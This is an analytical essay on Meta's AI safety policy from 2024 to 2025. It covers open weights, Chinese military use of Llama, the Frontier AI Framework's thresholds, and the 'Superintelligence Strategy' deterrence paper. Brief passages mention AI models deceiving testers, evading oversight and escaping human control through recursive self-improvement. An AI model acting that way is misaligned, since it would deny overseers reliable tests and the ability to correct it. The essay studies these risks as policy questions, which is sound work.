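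Zuckerberg agreed that this was a problem. He said most people would use the model as it came, but some would act in bad faith and "try to strip out all the bad stuff". He then argued that concentrated AI could be as dangerous as widespread AI. He was especially worried that an untrustworthy government or company could have a much stronger system than everyone else.

Zuckerberg accepted that some people would have a model without safeguards, and expected others to contain them. In the letter he argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to stop criminals. As evidence he cited Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch less sophisticated attackers. States that interfere in elections learn from each failure, but he told Patel that Meta was "at least winning" the arms race against them.

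But Meta owns those networks and can inspect and delete any post on them. A government has no similar control over what people do in a rented laboratory. Defending against hackers is closer to what Zuckerberg had in mind, because the owner of a computer system can use AI to find its security flaws before attackers do. When Patel asked whether bioweapons work the same way, Zuckerberg answered, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He suggested leaving some knowledge out of the training data, and said a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk if nobody else had AI to balance them.

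That answer is more careful than the letter that followed three months later, but it has the same gap as LeCun's argument that good AI will stop bad AI.

### China

Large states don't fit the pattern of strong defenders and weak attackers, so Zuckerberg discussed China separately. He thought that closing American models to keep them from China, as some people proposed, would fail because foreign spies are skilled, most technology companies are poorly protected against them, and a model fits on a thumb drive. (At two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes, which does fit on a large thumb drive.) He also thought that if models were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the leading ones, while universities and start-ups would go without.

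Theft is a real danger, but a spy may fail or get caught, and a company can improve its security. If the company publishes the weights, an adversary is certain to get them, for free and on the first day. Zuckerberg's argument works only if theft is so likely that publishing the weights makes little difference, and he gave little evidence for that.

In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that researchers tied to China's military had been using Llama, which they had not needed to steal. The article described a paper from that June by six researchers at three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had built ChatBIT, a system for gathering intelligence and answering military questions, by further training a 13-billion-parameter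 Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that the Chinese researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, and that ChatBIT scored higher on standard measures of translation and summarisation. ChatBIT also accurately described the US Army Research Laboratory when asked about it, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. Neither result is much evidence of how ChatBIT would perform on a battlefield, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. A separate group at a state aviation company used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, with a second AI system adjusting tactics in real time. In one simulation, this raised the jamming strategy's score by about 25 to 31%.

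It isn't clear which Llama ChatBIT used. Pomfret and Pang say it was Llama 2 but date that model to February 2023, when Meta had announced only the first Llama. Cheung also mentions Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* says only Llama-13B. If it was the first Llama, the researchers may have used the leaked weights, and ChatBIT would then be as much an example of a company failing to keep a model restricted as of a company giving one away.

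Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its rules, which was true, but the rules had not prevented it. Cheung calls the licence restrictions "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, noted that they are hard to enforce once a model is released.

Meta also argued that the episode was unimportant. Joelle Pineau, then one of its research leaders, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of word fragments that most models learn from. But Llama had already been through that larger training, and the researchers only had to add the military part. Pineau had a stronger case when she doubted that so little data gave the system much new ability. In another statement, quoted in Nover's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, the company said a "single, and outdated" model was irrelevant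 when China was already spending more than a trillion dollars to overtake America in AI.

Given what was known at the time, Meta was probably right that ChatBIT mattered little. The model was small and old, and China had capable labs of its own. That defence would be much less convincing if Meta released the best model in the world, and Zuckerberg had written in July that he expected Llama to lead the industry from 2025.

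Within days of the Reuters story, Meta opened Llama to American defence and security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). He did not mention the Chinese papers. He argued that the world would settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, and that this standard should be American.

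Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model that it said had cost far less than American ones. The Japan Times (2025) described the release as a test of Zuckerberg's strategy. It weakened his argument that open American models would become the standard, but supported his claim that closing them would not stop China from getting capable AI.

### The government's view

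A week after Llama 3.1 came out, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). President Biden had ordered the study in October 2023, and the agency received 332 comments. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not settle whether restrictions on open weights were justified, and did not rule out that they would be in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, if necessary by restricting access to models.

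Meta could keep releasing weights under this advice, but the agency did not endorse Zuckerberg's stronger claim that openness makes AI safer. It also measured marginal risk against all existing technology, including closed models, whereas he had suggested comparing a model with search results.

NTIA also acknowledged that if it waited for evidence, proof of a serious danger might come only after someone had developed or released a model capable of it. To get earlier warning, the agency wanted to track how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. If the gap is a year, people who discover a dangerous ability in a closed model have some time to prepare before anyone can download an open model with the same ability. Zuckerberg was proud that Llama 3.1 had nearly closed the gap, but by NTIA's reasoning this also left less time to prepare.

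### The conditions on openness

Zuckerberg told Patel in April 2024 that he was strongly in favour of open source but that "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed in some qualitative way and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. In July 2025 he repeated this condition with much more emphasis, writing that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

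Zuckerberg's support for releasing the weights also had a commercial condition. Patel asked whether he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop if it were completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," he said. He thought the decision would become harder if the model turned into "more of the product itself", because Meta would then be giving away what it sold, but he did not think AI had reached that point.

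The safety condition was vague. Patel asked what Meta would have to see in a future Llama to hesitate to release it, and Zuckerberg said this was hard to answer in the abstract. Bad behaviour mattered less to him than whether Meta could mitigate it. He compared this with social media, where Meta had gradually identified 18 or 19 categories of harm and built systems to detect each. A company can work that way while it controls the service, but before it releases a model's weights it has to know which harms it will be unable to mitigate afterwards.

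Patel also asked about a model that lied to its developers during training. Zuckerberg answered that he mostly saw hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, and that the deception he worried about most was people using AI to spread misinformation. He was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing its models for the foreseeable future.

Near the end, Patel said he wished Meta had a written framework, as some other laboratories did, listing the specific findings that would stop it from releasing a model. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side", but said Meta was concentrating on everyday harms such as fraud and violence. He guessed these would remain the main problem for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after. Until Meta wrote such a framework, Zuckerberg would have to judge which models were too dangerous to release.

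## The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

In May 2024, a month after Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta was concentrating on everyday harms, the company promised to write the kind of framework Patel had asked about. It published the Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1) on February 3, 2025. Meta (2025) committed to withholding some models and halting work on others. The commitment covers only models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical or biological weapons, and Meta itself judges when a model is that dangerous.

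### The promise in Seoul

Meta was one of sixteen companies that signed voluntary commitments at an AI summit in Seoul, published by the UK government as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, give examples, and explain what it would do when a model reached one. If it could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also agreed to assign roles and responsibilities for carrying out these commitments, and to define thresholds so that people could assess whether a model had crossed them.

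These promises were unenforceable, and several companies broke them. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed but only twelve had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Meta published its policy a few days before the deadline.

The deadline explains the framework's timing, so its publication is poor evidence that Meta's leaders had become more worried. The company's announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), presented the framework as fulfilling the Seoul commitment. Although the framework listed conditions for withholding models, the announcement also declared that open-sourcing AI "is not optional", because America's technological leadership and national security depended on it.

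### From outcome to decision

Meta started from the disasters it wanted to prevent, which it calls catastrophic outcomes, and worked backwards to the abilities a model would need to cause them. Three of the six outcomes concern computers:

- an AI system breaks into a well-defended company network without human help;
- an AI system finds and exploits unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can repair them;
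- criminals use AI to run elaborate scams on a scale that does widespread economic damage.

The other three concern weapons:

- people with low or moderate skills gain the ability to make known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact;
- skilled groups gain the ability to make biological weapons as harmful as the worst known ones;
- skilled groups develop high-impact biological weapons with new properties.

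For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, which describe how somebody might use a model to help cause it. Each scenario covers one essential part of the path to the disaster. Meta then identified the enabling capabilities, the abilities a model must have for the scenario to work. In the network example, an attacker uses a model to carry out the entire break-in for much less than criminals charge for the service. One of the enabling capabilities is solving hacking challenges as well as a professional.

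Meta first tests an early version of the model to see whether it is good enough at the enabling capabilities to be useful in a scenario, and calls this an "absence validation test". If the model falls short, Meta continues training and monitors how its abilities develop. If it does well, testers assess whether it could actually enable the scenario. They try to give it the tools a real attacker would add, and they may consider the attacker's money, materials and laboratory access. Meta typically repeats the tests near the end of training.

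The results place the model at one of three levels. The level depends partly on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

| Threshold | What Meta has found | What it will do | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate this in the planned form of release | Stop development | A small number of experts |
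| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable one | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release, with mitigations that depend on the test results | Depends on the release |

Meta promises to protect critical models from theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it could reject a protection as too expensive.

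### What the four criteria leave out

Meta considered only outcomes that met all four of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with that level of skill or at that cost, using existing tools.
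- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or could do nothing feasible to prevent them.

The third criterion excludes a model that only makes an existing danger somewhat more common. The last excludes harms that build up slowly enough for people to respond, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections. Meta did not apply the criteria very strictly, though. It included large-scale fraud, which is neither clearly instantaneous nor clearly irremediable, since scams usually take weeks and banks and police can sometimes stop them.

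Loss of control is not among the six outcomes, though the criteria don't obviously exclude it. It would be catastrophic, new and, by definition, irremediable, since it means that humans cannot feasibly regain control. The remaining criterion is plausibility, which depends partly on whether a threat can be simulated. Researchers had already built small simulations of models evading oversight. Meta could have argued that nobody knows how to simulate a whole AI takeover, but nobody can simulate a whole pandemic attack either, which is why Meta tests only one essential part of it.

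A better explanation is that Meta defines threat modelling as a study of how "threat actors could leverage" AI. Every scenario therefore requires someone who wants to do harm. This excludes cases where a system escapes its developers' control even though everyone involved means well, however plausible those cases may be.

The framework discusses deception and automated AI research, two abilities that worry people about loss of control, only as problems for testing. Meta wants its tests to account for deception because a deceptive model could make the results unreliable. It also considers automated AI research because a model that can do it might improve itself or other models after the tests. A model would not reach any threshold just by being able to do the work of Meta's own researchers.

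By the end of 2025, eight of the twelve published policies in METR's comparison covered loss of control, automated AI research or something close to them. The exceptions were those of Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA. Meta also left out radiological and nuclear weapons and large-scale manipulation, which some of the other policies covered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta for publishing any criteria for including risks, but points out that Meta never explained why the risks it left out don't meet them.

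### "Uniquely enable"

The critical threshold depends on whether a model uniquely enables a threat scenario. Meta defines this in an appendix to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model" and that the model is "an essential controlling factor", so helping a great deal is not enough.

Suppose Meta has a new model, and testers give small teams a difficult task that stands in for part of an attack. With textbooks and the internet, 5% of the teams succeed, compared with 40% with Meta's model. But 40% also succeed with a model that a rival already offers.

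Meta's model clearly helps attackers, but it isn't critical risk under the definition, because they could use the rival's model and the scenario would occur anyway. It may not be high risk either. Meta describes uplift studies as comparisons with a control group that has only existing resources, and it counts existing AI models among those resources. The uplift is 35 percentage points over teams with textbooks but zero over teams with the rival's model, so Meta could use the second comparison to classify its own model as moderate risk and release the weights.

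This is a marginal-risk comparison, and it makes sense if the rival's weights are already free to download. But if the rival's model is closed, its safeguards may hold, and perhaps only 10% of the teams would succeed with the public version. Once Meta releases its weights, attackers can remove the refusals and get the full 40%. A careful tester would compare that with the rival's public version and find an uplift of 30 points. Meta promises to test a model in light of how it plans to release it, which supports this comparison, but it doesn't say which version of a rival's model the control group should have.

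The baseline for comparison also shifts as new models come out. If each model raises the success rate by five points over the one before, seven releases will take it from 5% to 40%, though none may look significant on its own. Stelling and colleagues found several companies measuring risk against their competitors in this way, and warned that standards could weaken across the industry. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, uses a fixed baseline for novices making biological or chemical weapons. It compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. By that standard, Meta's hypothetical model would still count as a 35-point increase even if rivals caught up.

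The Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for binding AI rules, raised the same problem in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary published the month the framework appeared. It asked whether a model would count as unique if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. It also objected that a model must have all the enabling capabilities to exceed a threshold, so one that helps with a single important step might not count. This is a fair criticism of the critical threshold. The high threshold could in principle catch such a model, since it requires only significant uplift, but Meta says little about when it would run the study needed to find that uplift.

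The distinction between critical and high risk is also unclear, because some of the scenarios include a price for the attack. A model that makes a familiar kind of attack far cheaper could be rated high because it gives significant uplift, or critical because nobody could have carried out the attack at that price without it. Meta would have to withhold the model in either case, but it could continue training it only if the rating were high.

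### How a critical model can become a high one

When a model first appears critical, Meta promises to pause development, investigate, and try to reduce the risk. It then looks for other barriers between the threat scenario and the disaster. If it finds any, it adds threat scenarios to the framework to cover them and tests the model again. Meta can then classify the model as high instead of critical under the revised framework and resume development. If it finds no other barriers, development stays paused until Meta has adequate mitigations.

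Suppose a model can guide a small group through the design of a weapon, and Meta's scenario covers only the design. If the group still can't obtain a necessary ingredient, the model has not yet made the attack possible, and Meta can reasonably take that into account. But Meta would be revising the threshold because a model had crossed it, after it had already spent a great deal on that model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group to which Meta belongs, describes thresholds as "predefined notions of risk" in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A threshold that the company can redefine after seeing the result offers much less protection.

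Meta still couldn't publicly release a model rated high risk in this way, but it could keep making the model more capable. The remaining barrier might not last, because someone could start selling the missing ingredient or a later version of the model might explain how to make it.

Meta could also avoid stopping development by changing its release plans. A model is critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". If the company had planned to release the weights, it could instead offer the model through its own products and filter what users ask. That would improve safety, and it is probably the most important practical option in the document. Of the mitigations Meta lists, misuse filters and country blocks work only while Meta runs the model itself, and users who have the weights can undo safety training. Staged release gives people time to prepare, but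 the weights still end up in circulation. Read strictly, the framework should push Meta towards closed releases as its models become more dangerous, although Meta wrote in the same document that it intended to continue releasing models openly.

### Who decides, and by what measure

The framework contains no numbers that would settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Meta explains in a footnote that testing cannot yet measure uplift definitively, so experts discuss the evidence and senior decision-makers approve a conclusion. The explanation is honest, and most other companies also avoided firm numbers. But reasonable people could disagree about whether the 35-point uplift in the example above was "significant", and an outsider could not show that Meta had chosen wrongly. That falls short of the Seoul promise that people should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

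Meta is also vague about who makes the decision. "A leadership team" can ask for more tests, demand more mitigations or approve the release. Meta doesn't name the officers on that team, explain how they settle disagreements or give anyone a veto. Since Zuckerberg controls the company, he can presumably overrule them. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 15% for risk governance. Anthropic scored highest, with 49%.

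For models below the critical threshold, Meta's leadership team weighs benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release them. Meta admits that neither can be measured well and that subjective judgement is unavoidable. Weighing benefits is reasonable, since they are the reason for building the model. But high-risk models are also below the critical threshold, and Meta doesn't explain whether large benefits could ever justify releasing one despite the rule against it, though its table suggests they couldn't. Benefits can at least influence which mitigations Meta considers adequate, because it wants measures that don't eliminate the benefits it hoped for.

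A more basic uncertainty is which models the framework covers. In the opening section, Meta applies it to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, the wording used in the Seoul commitments, but the appendix defines frontier AI as models that "exceed" them. If Meta were trying to catch up and built a model exactly as capable as OpenAI's best, the framework would cover it under the first definition but not the second. Under the second, Meta could release a series of models just behind the leader without ever applying its own rules.

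These gaps mattered more once governments began to rely on such documents. California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for a large developer that violates its own framework. As Stelling and colleagues note, it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation, and one would be especially hard to prove against a company that had promised to use its judgement.

### The case for starting from outcomes

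Many companies set thresholds by capability, such as a model's ability to give expert advice on biology. That ability helps both people who develop vaccines and people who want to start an epidemic, so a high score in biology doesn't show how much danger a model adds. Meta argues it is better to ask whether the model would let somebody complete a particular attack. It also expects its list of outcomes to last longer than a list of abilities, because the technology will change faster than the disasters people want to avoid.

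The Frontier Model Forum gives some support to outcome-based thresholds in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Developers using them test how much a model would help a malicious person complete a scenario written in advance, which connects the model to the final harm. But the Forum calls capability thresholds "a compelling compromise" because they are easier to measure than risk itself.

Another advantage of Meta's approach is that it makes a company describe the attacks it has in mind, so critics can dispute them. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta came first on risk modelling with 41%, because it had published concrete scenarios and the paths leading to them. It came fourth overall with 21%, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and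 G42 (24%), whose framework SaferAI had helped to write.

Every company scored low, and the scores measure only what each has written down. AI Lab Watch, which also scores what companies do, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of DeepMind.

The best arguments for the framework's design don't justify its weakest part, the word "uniquely". Meta could have kept its outcomes and scenarios while asking whether a model would make an attack much more likely, or while comparing each model with the tools available in a fixed year.

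### What Meta reported for Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4, including its weights, on April 5, 2025, two months after the framework. The model card, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct* (2025), describes the model and its tests and has a section on critical risks. In it, Meta reports that it identified the abilities an attacker would need, designed challenges to test for them, and ran these on Llama 4 and competing models. It concluded that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes".

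Meta describes testing whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, but it doesn't report the results or place the model at one of the framework's three thresholds. Readers have to infer from the release that Meta considered the risk moderate.

The *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an assessment of AI companies by CRFM, a Stanford University research centre, gave Meta credit for publishing its thresholds and listing the risks it had considered. It gave no credit for the risk tests, because Meta had not disclosed the results. It also found no disclosure of whether anyone outside Meta had tested the model before release.

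Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, made the same complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He thought companies' safety frameworks were generally "quite weak or at least vague", and he had a particular reason to distrust Meta's unpublished results. In some earlier cyber tests, Meta had done a very poor job of drawing out its model's abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman didn't think the earlier model had been dangerous, but he argued that Meta's tests could not have shown it was safe.

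Llama 4 probably wasn't dangerous either, and its disappointing performance makes this easier to believe. So the release doesn't show that Meta broke its new rules. But it gave outsiders their first chance to see how Meta applied them, and they had to rely on the company's word about biological weapons, the most serious risk in the framework.

### How far Meta had moved

The Center for AI Policy called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession" after the company's long campaign for open source. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky to release* contrasted the admission with Zuckerberg's wish to make artificial general intelligence available to everyone. In April 2024 Zuckerberg had told Patel only that Meta might hold back a model if its abilities changed qualitatively. Ten months later, the company described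 six outcomes that would justify holding one back. It also promised to stop development, which went beyond anything Zuckerberg had told Patel.

The high-risk threshold also conflicts with the claim in Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter that large institutions can contain criminals who have similar models. If that were always true, Meta could safely release a model that gave significant help with a biological attack, because defenders would have it too. By promising not to release such a model, Meta accepted that attackers might sometimes benefit more than defenders.

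The framework left out loss of control, which was consistent with what LeCun had argued since 2019. He had never ruled out misuse, and he had said that engineers would simply not build an unsafe system, which the critical threshold made company policy. Meta contrasted the outcomes it chose to cover with "theoretical risks" from abilities that its technology might never have. It added loss of control when it rewrote the framework in April 2026, and also replaced "uniquely enable" with a looser test for most thresholds.

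## The founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025

Meta released Llama 4 two months after it published the framework, and the model's poor reception persuaded Zuckerberg that the company was falling behind. Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI, and Zuckerberg hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Wang had recently co-written a paper on catastrophic risk that contradicted much of what LeCun and Zuckerberg had been arguing.

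### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Llama 4 was competitive by Meta's own figures. Its Maverick model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a range of standard tests, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An experimental version of Maverick also took second place on Chatbot Arena, an influential leaderboard. Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that visitors to the site enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings.

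People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it answered differently from the version on the LMArena leaderboard. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", The Decoder (2025) reported. The customised model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd, below GPT-4o and other models that had mostly been out for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

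Meta had described its entry as an "experimental chat version", so it had not fully hidden the difference. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called the accusations "simply not true" (Neowin, *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*). But *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the academic paper that Willison discusses, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. If a company tests 27 versions and publishes only the best score, that score will overstate the model's performance, partly because of luck. This did not concern catastrophic risk, but it gave outsiders another reason not to take Meta's unpublished safety results on trust.

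Meta was training a larger model, Behemoth, which it also used to teach the smaller ones. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each word fragment. An early version beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several tests but lost to OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and Meta had not yet released one.

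Meta planned to release its Behemoth model in April 2025, then postponed the release to June, and then to "fall or later", according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Nusca (2025) in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. Its engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Crouse (2025), in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, adds that critics inside and outside the company wondered whether large models had stopped improving. The reported reasons for the delay all concerned performance, not safety.

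### The Scale AI deal and the June memo

Scale AI prepares and labels the data that companies use to train models, and its customers included Google and OpenAI. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the shares were non-voting and the price valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Wang, who was 28, left Scale to join Meta. ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment* describes buying 49% as a way to bring in a company's people while avoiding the attention from regulators that taking control might have attracted.

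Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) to employees on June 30, in a memo that Fortune (2025) published in full. He wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that he would do what it took for Meta to lead. MSL included the Llama teams, the AI product teams, FAIR and a new laboratory for the next generation of models. This reversed Meta's 2022 decision to distribute AI work among the product teams. Wang became chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, an investor who had run the software site GitHub, joined him to lead products and applied research.

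Zuckerberg named 11 other recruits in the memo. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a voice AI start-up. He credited them with work on reasoning, image generation, voice and running models efficiently, but credited nobody with work on safety. He didn't mention risk in the memo. He didn't mention open source either, though he promised further versions of Llama.

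Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Altman was competing for the same people, which is a reason to treat his figure with some caution, but Meta was clearly willing to spend a great deal. It planned to invest between $64 billion and $72 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, up from $28 billion in 2023. Zuckerberg told employees that "our company structure allows us to move with vastly greater conviction and boldness", presumably referring to his control of shareholder votes.

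Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* that Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, one of the recruits from OpenAI, as the lab's chief scientist in late July. Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4. LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR and now reported to Wang.

In August, Wang reorganised the lab into four groups: TBD Lab, the newcomers' small group, which he led and which would train the most advanced models; FAIR, the research laboratory LeCun had founded; products and applied research, under Friedman; and infrastructure. In October he cut about 600 jobs from the other three groups, so the cuts fell mainly on the organisation Meta already had. TBD Lab lost no jobs and continued to hire. Wang told employees that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

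### What Wang had written about risk

In March 2025, three months before he joined Meta, Wang published a long paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats advanced AI as a danger comparable to nuclear weapons and discusses how governments can survive it.

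Their main argument is about deterrence. If one country rushes to build superintelligence and loses control of it, every other country is in danger. If the country keeps control, it may be able to build weapons that leave its rivals at its mercy. Both outcomes threaten the rivals, so they have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

They also have the means to stop it. Their spies can find out what the project is doing, and their hackers can secretly sabotage the training or openly attack the data centre's cooling and power supply. If that fails, they can destroy the building with missiles. The authors doubt that any country could protect itself against all of this. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

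A country that expects such attacks has much less reason to try. If its project has a 50% chance of success when left alone, but rivals would wreck it nine times out of ten, that chance falls to 5%. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it more or less exists already. The paper says it is describing these incentives, not calling for attacks. To keep the situation stable, it recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. It also recommends that they get better at sabotage by hacking, so that nobody needs to use missiles.

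One difficulty with deterrence is that rivals have to agree on when an AI project has become intolerable. A nuclear launch is obvious, but an AI project may approach superintelligence gradually and look much like ordinary commercial work. A government could attack too early out of fear or wait until it was too late. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper, considers deterrence promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If companies became very good at resisting hackers, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also argues that deterrence would slow AI down without permanently stopping it. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably agree, because they do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that countries will eventually build superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

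"Superintelligence Strategy" is much further from LeCun's position on loss of control. LeCun expected gradual progress that would leave people time to correct mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", their version of recursive self-improvement, with no human researchers involved. Their example is an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, the systems would do a decade of research in a year. They write that if people started this at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards, "losing control is highly likely and the default", and that there may be only one chance to get it right.

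### Weights and weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues also reject the idea that widely available AI generally favours defenders. They point out that a cure for a new pathogen takes time to develop, and that operators of power grids and water systems often leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. They call the "hands-off" strategy neither credible nor coherent. Its supporters want American companies to keep publishing the weights of advanced models because they think AI favours defence. Zuckerberg had made a similar case in his open letter eight months earlier, although he had kept the option of withholding a dangerous model.

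The paper accepts that releasing weights has benefits, including for safety research. But because nobody can undo a release, it argues that companies should weigh the risks and benefits each time instead of promising openness in advance. It calls releasing a model that could create weapons of mass destruction irresponsible, and proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

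A company that keeps its weights private also has to stop people from stealing them. The paper recommends ordinary precautions, such as giving employees access only if they need it and requiring more than a password to log in. It also warns that insiders might leak a model because they believe everyone should have it. But it advises companies against trying to secure themselves against a superpower. That could take years and would mean removing many Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies.

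Zuckerberg had also argued that American companies could not keep their models from China, and concluded that closing the models would achieve little. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much the same premise but conclude the opposite. They argue that a Chinese intelligence agency that steals a model has reason to keep it to itself, whereas a public release also gives it to terrorists, who are far more likely to make a bioweapon. Their argument is stronger than Zuckerberg's, at least for models that would really help with such a weapon. It doesn't show that Meta was wrong to release Llama 3.1, which was probably well short of being able to give that help.

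The paper is good evidence of what Wang was willing to put his name to, but it had three authors, and he may not have agreed with every line. Scale also had contracts with the American military, so it stood to gain if governments treated AI as a matter of national security. Wang did not contradict the paper by joining Meta. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls a voluntary pause unrealistic and favors keeping America competitive. It objects to a reckless race and to fully automated AI research under competitive pressure, but a company can try to build very capable AI without doing either.

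### Daniel Gross and Safe Superintelligence

Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked with Friedman, joined Meta at about the same time. Since June 2024 he had run Safe Superintelligence, which he founded with the researcher Daniel Levy and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. The founders had promised to build a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing before it was ready, so that commercial pressure would not make them hurry. According to a CNBC report cited by ETCentric, Meta tried to buy the company and Sutskever refused.

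Gross had helped found Safe Superintelligence on the idea that superintelligence was achievable and dangerous enough to need special care. This sets him apart from LeCun. But he left for Meta, which wanted AI products for billions of people, the kind of pressure Safe Superintelligence was supposed to avoid. Unlike Wang, he hadn't published a detailed argument about risk, so his old job is weak evidence of how he would act in the new one.

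### Who was responsible for safety

Zuckerberg put no one in charge of safety in the June memo, but the lab later set up teams for it. Meta's *AI Research Scientist*, a job advertisement for the Safety Alignment team, gives the team's purpose as "advancing the safe development and deployment of superintelligent AI". The team designs methods to make models behave safely, prepares data and tests the results. Felix Binder, a researcher on the alignment team, describes a more ambitious project in a profile for MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. Binder wants to shape a model's values early in training so that they survive the later stages. This research makes sense only if ordinary training might not produce the values developers want, the problem LeCun had expected engineers to solve with guardrails.

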